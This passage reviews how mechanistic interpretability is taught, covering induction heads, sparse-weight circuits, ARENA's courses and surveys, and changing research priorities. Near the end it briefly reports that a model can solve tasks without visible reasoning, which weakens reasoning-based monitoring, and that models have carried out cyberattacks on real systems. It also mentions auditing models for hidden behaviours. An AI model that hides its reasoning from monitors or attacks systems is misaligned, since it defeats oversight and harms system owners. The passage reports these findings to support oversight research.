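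Once formed, the heads vary more than the exercises suggest. Saanum (2025) found that some attend more to the token after the most recent occurrence of the repeated token, and others to the token after the earliest. Some also use the context before the repeated token, which fits the gain Redwood researchers got from using three tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes two kinds of head that work in parallel in large language models. Token induction heads copy verbatim, and concept induction heads copy meaning, which helps with translation. Textbook treatments have been slow to reflect the scrubbing results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in the two-layer model, though it adds that the mechanism is more complex in larger ones. The circuit can produce induction, but the trained heads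 that Redwood tested relied on a good deal more.

#### Models with few non-zero weights

The solutions to the exercises are matrices of zeros with a few 1s, whereas nearly every weight in an ordinary trained model is non-zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models that look more like the exercises (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 non-zero in the sparsest models. They then deleted the parts a model didn't need for a given task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

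One circuit predicts whether a string in Python code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. An MLP layer first computes two numbers for the opening mark. The first is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value, so it attends from the last token to the opening mark and copies the mark's type. The circuit has nine connections, and a reader of the exercises could check it by hand.

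Another circuit is close to the one built in Exercise 3. It tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it against the stored copy and retrieves the type. This circuit is less tidy, with 100 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could understand it without data from the specific task.

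Understanding a circuit also let researchers predict a failure. One model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the opening brackets in the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists did cause errors, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

However, a small circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main result on models trained on simple stories and then tested the deletion procedure. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95 per cent accuracy on a nonsense task, in which "when" had to follow sentences about girls and "is" had to follow sentences about boys. In a circuit for choosing "he" or "she", the attention head spread its attention evenly over the text, but in the full model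 it attended strongly to the name.

In a further test, Drori used sentences with two names, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", but ran the deletion procedure only on those where the names differed in gender. Many of the resulting circuits chose the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, so they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model got 81 per cent of those cases right. Drori attributes the failure to the deletion procedure and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also replaced deleted activity with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in their circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

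Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to explain the most capable models in full.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) comes nearest to the exercises' aim of understanding single weights. The researchers set one weight at a time to zero, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15 and 9.6 per cent of the non-zero weights they sampled in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. These rules describe when a weight matters, but not the algorithm it is part of. The researchers also sampled only MLP weights, which the exercises leave out.

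## Later courses and the evidence that exercises train researchers

### From pencil and paper to code

The courses that followed the 2021 paper mostly have learners examine trained models with code, and they show little documented influence from Anthropic's exercises. The clearest link is in *Chapter 8* of Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum, a self-study syllabus that lists the paper as optional reading and mentions its "accompanying exercises and videos". For practice, Hilton suggests either of two projects, neither of which involves setting weights by hand. Learners can train a small image classifier on handwritten digits and try to work out how it recognises them, or, to concentrate on transformers, find the induction heads in GPT-2.

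Neel Nanda, who worked with Olah on transformer circuits at Anthropic, also links the paper to the later tutorials. When Filan (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was doing independent research and producing teaching resources. One of his resources is a template notebook in which the learner writes GPT-2 from scratch, with automatic tests along the way. Another is TransformerLens, a code library for inspecting a model's weights and internal activity and changing that activity while the model runs.

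Checking an answer to Anthropic's exercises can require learners to multiply matrices. Automatic tests remove that work, for example by comparing the output of a learner's code for a GPT-2 layer with the real layer's output. In *mech-interp-basics*, Yadati describes writing a transformer by following a later course and testing its layers this way against the GPT model in Nanda's library.

That course is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which describes itself as a four-to-five-week bootcamp that teaches machine learning engineering with a focus on AI safety (ARENA, 2025). Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote the interpretability tutorials it uses. According to a study-group member's notes, titled *ARENA*, the course grew out of MLAB, an earlier bootcamp by Redwood Research. ARENA overlaps with Anthropic's exercises in subject matter, but that material could just as easily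 have come from the paper itself. Induction heads are still central to the course. *Unit 2*, a version of the same material from another training organisation, BlueDot, includes them in one of its two core sets and makes topics such as modular arithmetic optional.

### Finding an induction head in a trained model

In Exercise 3, the reader builds an induction head from scratch. In an older version of ARENA's course, the learner uses TransformerLens to find the induction heads in a trained two-layer model. Yadati's list of steps runs from attention patterns and detectors to attribution and ablation. An unofficial guide, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, covers the weights last, as the evidence for the mechanism.

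The learner first displays each head's attention pattern as a grid, with a row for each attending token and a column for each attended one. A previous-token head appears as a bright stripe just beside the diagonal. A detector then scores each head by averaging the attention A_(i,i−1) over all positions i, so a perfect previous-token head scores 1.

To study induction heads, the learner uses repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues did. *Opening the box*, arena-in-12-weeks' study site for the course, starts with 50 random tokens. Suppose these follow a START token and are then repeated in the same order. No model can predict the first 50 better than chance, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, its expected average loss on them is at least ln(50,000), or about 10.8. If the loss drops sharply on the repeat, the model must be using the earlier copy.

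A token at position i in the repeat has its earlier copy at i − 50, and the token that followed that copy is at i − 49. A head's induction score is therefore the average of A_(i,i−49) for i from 51 to 100. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far scores about 0.014, so a head that scores 0.5 stands out.

Attention patterns show where a head attends, but not whether this affects the prediction. Direct logit attribution measures part of the effect. The final residual stream vector is a sum, so the scores for the next token are a sum too:

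scores = W_U x_0 + W_U h_1 + W_U h_2 + …

Here W_U is the unembedding, x_0 is the current token's embedding, and each h is one head's output (ignoring layer normalisation). The learner can see how much each head adds to the correct token's score. This method can miss the previous-token head, which matters because the induction head uses its output but may add almost nothing to the correct token's score directly.

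Ablation detects such indirect effects. The learner replaces a head's output with zeros, reruns the model and records how much the loss rises. Removing the previous-token head should damage induction badly, even if that head's direct attribution was close to zero. But if two induction heads do the same job, removing either one alone may barely change the loss, and the learner could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

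The weights show how the two heads connect. With W_E for the embedding and superscripts for the layers, the learner can compute

M = (W_Q^2 W_E)^T W_K^2 W_O^1 W_V^1 W_E

The entry of M in row a and column b is the score that a current token a gives to a position preceded by token b. If the largest entries lie on the diagonal, the head looks for positions preceded by the current token, which is K-composition as in Exercise 3. In that exercise, the reader chooses the directions that connect the two heads. In a trained model they are unlabelled, so the learner has to test whether W_K^2 reads the directions that W_O^1 writes to.

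The two exercises leave different gaps in a learner's knowledge. A learner can find the correct head by averaging the right stripe of an attention pattern without understanding why two layers are necessary. Solving Exercise 3 teaches them why, but doesn't show them a head that only partly follows the algorithm, like those in Redwood's causal scrubbing experiments.

Learners also combine materials. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, someone following Hilton's syllabus reports finishing the exercise in about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material on the topic.

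### Challenges with an automatic score

Acelas designed three challenges modeled on capture-the-flag contests in cybersecurity, where participants break into a system to recover a hidden string of text. Acelas argues that many ways of learning interpretability lack a clear objective that learners can use to judge whether they have discovered anything. Solvers upload their answers to CodaBench, a competition website that scores them automatically.

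A challenge by Acelas is closer to Anthropic's exercises than anything in the ARENA set above. It uses a two-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that has learned to recognise palindromes, sequences whose second half mirrors the first. Acelas set all the weights of one first-layer head to zero, and the solver has to write new ones by hand, without using gradient descent or looking at the original weights. The original model made mistakes on some sequences, but the repaired model can avoid all mistakes if this head has the right weights. Acelas credits McDougall, who trained the model, and recommends the ARENA curriculum.

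The reasoning needed is similar to that of Exercise 2. Including START and an end marker, each sequence has 22 positions, numbered 0 to 21, so the mirror image of position i is 21 − i. If positions were points on a circle, as in Exercise 2, a head could attend to the mirror image by multiplying each pair of query rows by

[cos 21α, sin 21α; sin 21α, −cos 21α]

This matrix is a reflection, whereas the previous-token head in Exercise 2 needed a rotation. The score becomes cos(α(21 − i − j)), which peaks at j = 21 − i. But a trained model's positions may not lie on neat circles, and its other three heads already require input in a certain form. The solver has to work out these conventions before choosing any weights.

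In another challenge, solvers study a model that adds binary numbers. They may run it only on texts of up to 9 tokens, and must predict its output on texts of 24 tokens, where it does a related but different task. The last challenge is to find five hidden patterns that change a model's behaviour, each covering about 10,000 of the possible inputs. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts at these two challenges and acknowledged that they might be impossible with current tools, so failing them would be weak evidence of a learner's lack of skill.

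The palindrome challenge combines hand-set weights, a trained model and an objective score. But the score measures only whether the answer is right, not whether the solver obeyed the rules against shortcuts or understood the model.

### What an experienced teacher advises

Nanda's advice to newcomers has moved further from the style of the 2021 exercises. At first, Nanda recommended that they spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals. He also advised them to develop an intuition for which algorithms a transformer can and can't implement, which the exercises give practice in. His advice included concrete tests of progress, such as understanding 80 per cent of the solutions in McDougall's induction-head tutorial.

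By September 2025 Nanda was advising learners to spend at most a month on the basics and learn the rest by doing research. After the basics, they would spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, then move on to longer projects in one- or two-week sprints. Nanda reasons that people learn fastest where feedback is fastest. Running and interpreting an experiment gives feedback in minutes or hours, but finding out whether a research question was worth asking can take months.

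The basics still include writing a simple transformer from scratch, for which Nanda recommends ARENA. The essential techniques are now activation patching (swapping activity between runs to see what changes), linear probes (simple classifiers trained on internal activity), sparse autoencoders (which split activity into more readable parts) and looking at the texts that most activate a component. None of these techniques requires the learner to work out a model's weights.

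Nanda also recommends using AI models as tutors. The learner gives the model a review of the field, explains each technique to it and asks for corrections. The learner should pretend that someone else wrote the explanation, to avoid flattery. This gives pen-and-paper exercises some of the quick feedback that used to require code. Nanda warns that the models have odd weaknesses and expects the advice on them to become outdated quickly.

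This advice is the expert judgement of Nanda, who has taught many newcomers and calls it highly opinionated. Nanda didn't compare learners who followed it with learners who spent longer on fundamentals. Nanda also notes that many of the recommended resources are Nanda's own.

### What ARENA's surveys measure

ARENA publishes more evidence than advice of this kind can offer. It surveys its participants before and after each run, and they rate their own skills out of ten. ARENA's seventh run took place in January and February 2026, and ARENA's eighth in May and June:

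| | Seventh run | Eighth run |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants surveyed | 29 | 26 |
| Skill in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Estimated time to learn the interpretability week alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Everyone who finished took part in the surveys, and the figures exclude only one person, who left the eighth run partway through. Selection weakens the evidence more than missing answers do. Fewer than one in twenty applicants to the eighth run completed it. ARENA chose participants partly for technical ability, through a coding test and interviews, and twelve of the 26 had or were working towards a doctorate. They might have learned much of this in the same five weeks without the course, and ARENA reports no comparison group that would show how much.

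Self-ratings are also a poor measure of skill, because people who learn more about a subject may change their idea of what a 4 or a 7 means. To check for this, ARENA asked participants at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the eighth run, most thought their ratings were broadly accurate, a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low, and two thought they had rated themselves too high. In the seventh run, the three answers were about equally common. The eighth run's answers are reassuring about its average, but they also rely on participants' judgment of their own skill.

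The ratings for specific tasks are more informative about the exercises. After the eighth run, participants rated their confidence at 9.2 for building a one-layer transformer from scratch, 7.9 for identifying circuits and only 6.3 for mechanistic interpretability in general. They were most confident about what they had just practised, which suggests that coding exercises teach the tasks they cover well, but is weaker evidence that the skill extends to open research problems. Several participants also said that they or others got through only about half of the interpretability material.

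The estimates of self-study time compare ARENA with a hypothetical in which participants learn the same material alone. They reflect the value of teachers, partners and a timetable, and provide almost no evidence about whether these exercises are better than others. One participant in the eighth run said the main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

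Six of the 26 participants in ARENA's eighth run had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and ARENA attributes two of those directly to the course. In the seventh run, four participants were in hiring processes, one of them because of ARENA. ARENA also lists the evaluator METR, the safety organisation Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers. One can't calculate a success rate from that list without knowing how many alumni went elsewhere or where similar applicants ended up.

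#### What controlled trials can add

Controlled comparisons from ordinary science teaching do favour active work. Freeman and colleagues pooled 225 studies of undergraduate courses in *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (2014). Active learning raised scores on exams and similar tests by 0.47 standard deviations compared with traditional lectures, and the average failure rate was about 22 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under lectures.

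That result supports solving problems over only listening to explanations. It doesn't favour working out weights by hand over writing code, since both are active learning. Undergraduate exam questions also have known answers, whereas researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and when an explanation is good enough.

ARENA could test this more directly, because it has many more applicants than places. It could draw lots among nearly equal applicants, then some months later ask everyone in the draw to explain an unfamiliar model. To test Anthropic's exercises in particular, it could randomly assign half of a cohort to do Exercise 3 before looking for induction heads in code. Scored challenges like those of Acelas would provide a measure that doesn't depend on learners' self-ratings.

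### Whether weight-level skill still pays

A well-taught skill is of little use to a researcher if the field no longer needs it, and two leading interpretability teams have moved away from full reverse engineering. Smith (2025) and seven co-authors, including Nanda and McDougall, describe the change at Google DeepMind in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up ambitious reverse engineering as its main aim to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. Nanda and McDougall, two of the people who did most to teach newcomers about circuits, therefore now have different research priorities.

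Anthropic followed a year later with an update on the website that hosts the exercises. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey cites urgency as much as difficulty. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving tasks without writing out its reasoning, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems, which makes tools that inspect internal activity more urgent. Recent incidents, including cyberattacks by models on real systems, have also created a need for investigators who can work out why a model acted as it did. They need to understand model internals, but they can often find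 the reason without accounting for every weight.

ARENA's interpretability week now includes linear probes, attribution graphs (diagrams of how internal features contribute to an output) and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activity). One participant in the eighth run asked whether the course should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the field's shifting priorities.

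The case for studying a network's own parts has also become stronger. In October 2026, two months before Lindsey's update, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had been too pessimistic about individual neurons, the units of MLP layers. Many had believed that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that anyone studying those neurons first had to train a second model to separate the concepts. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixing to weak tools, flawed architectures and neurons that expand from one concept to related ones.

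In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity one includes, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes the work but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to models with unpublished architectures.

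Readable neurons would make studying a network directly more worthwhile, but they wouldn't necessarily create work for people who can work out weights on paper. Cammarata pictures AI agents running the experiments at large scale. Anthropic's exercises also cover only attention, so they give no practice with neurons.

Work on neurons continues in Anthropic's fellowship programme, where the ideas behind the exercises are directly useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) start from the fact that an MLP neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. That vector is a column of a weight matrix, just as each column of W_O in the exercises is a direction in which a head writes. Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could serve as safety tools without further training. The neurons detected harmful text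 better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also built auditing methods that find a model's hidden behaviours from its weights by comparing each neuron before and after further training.
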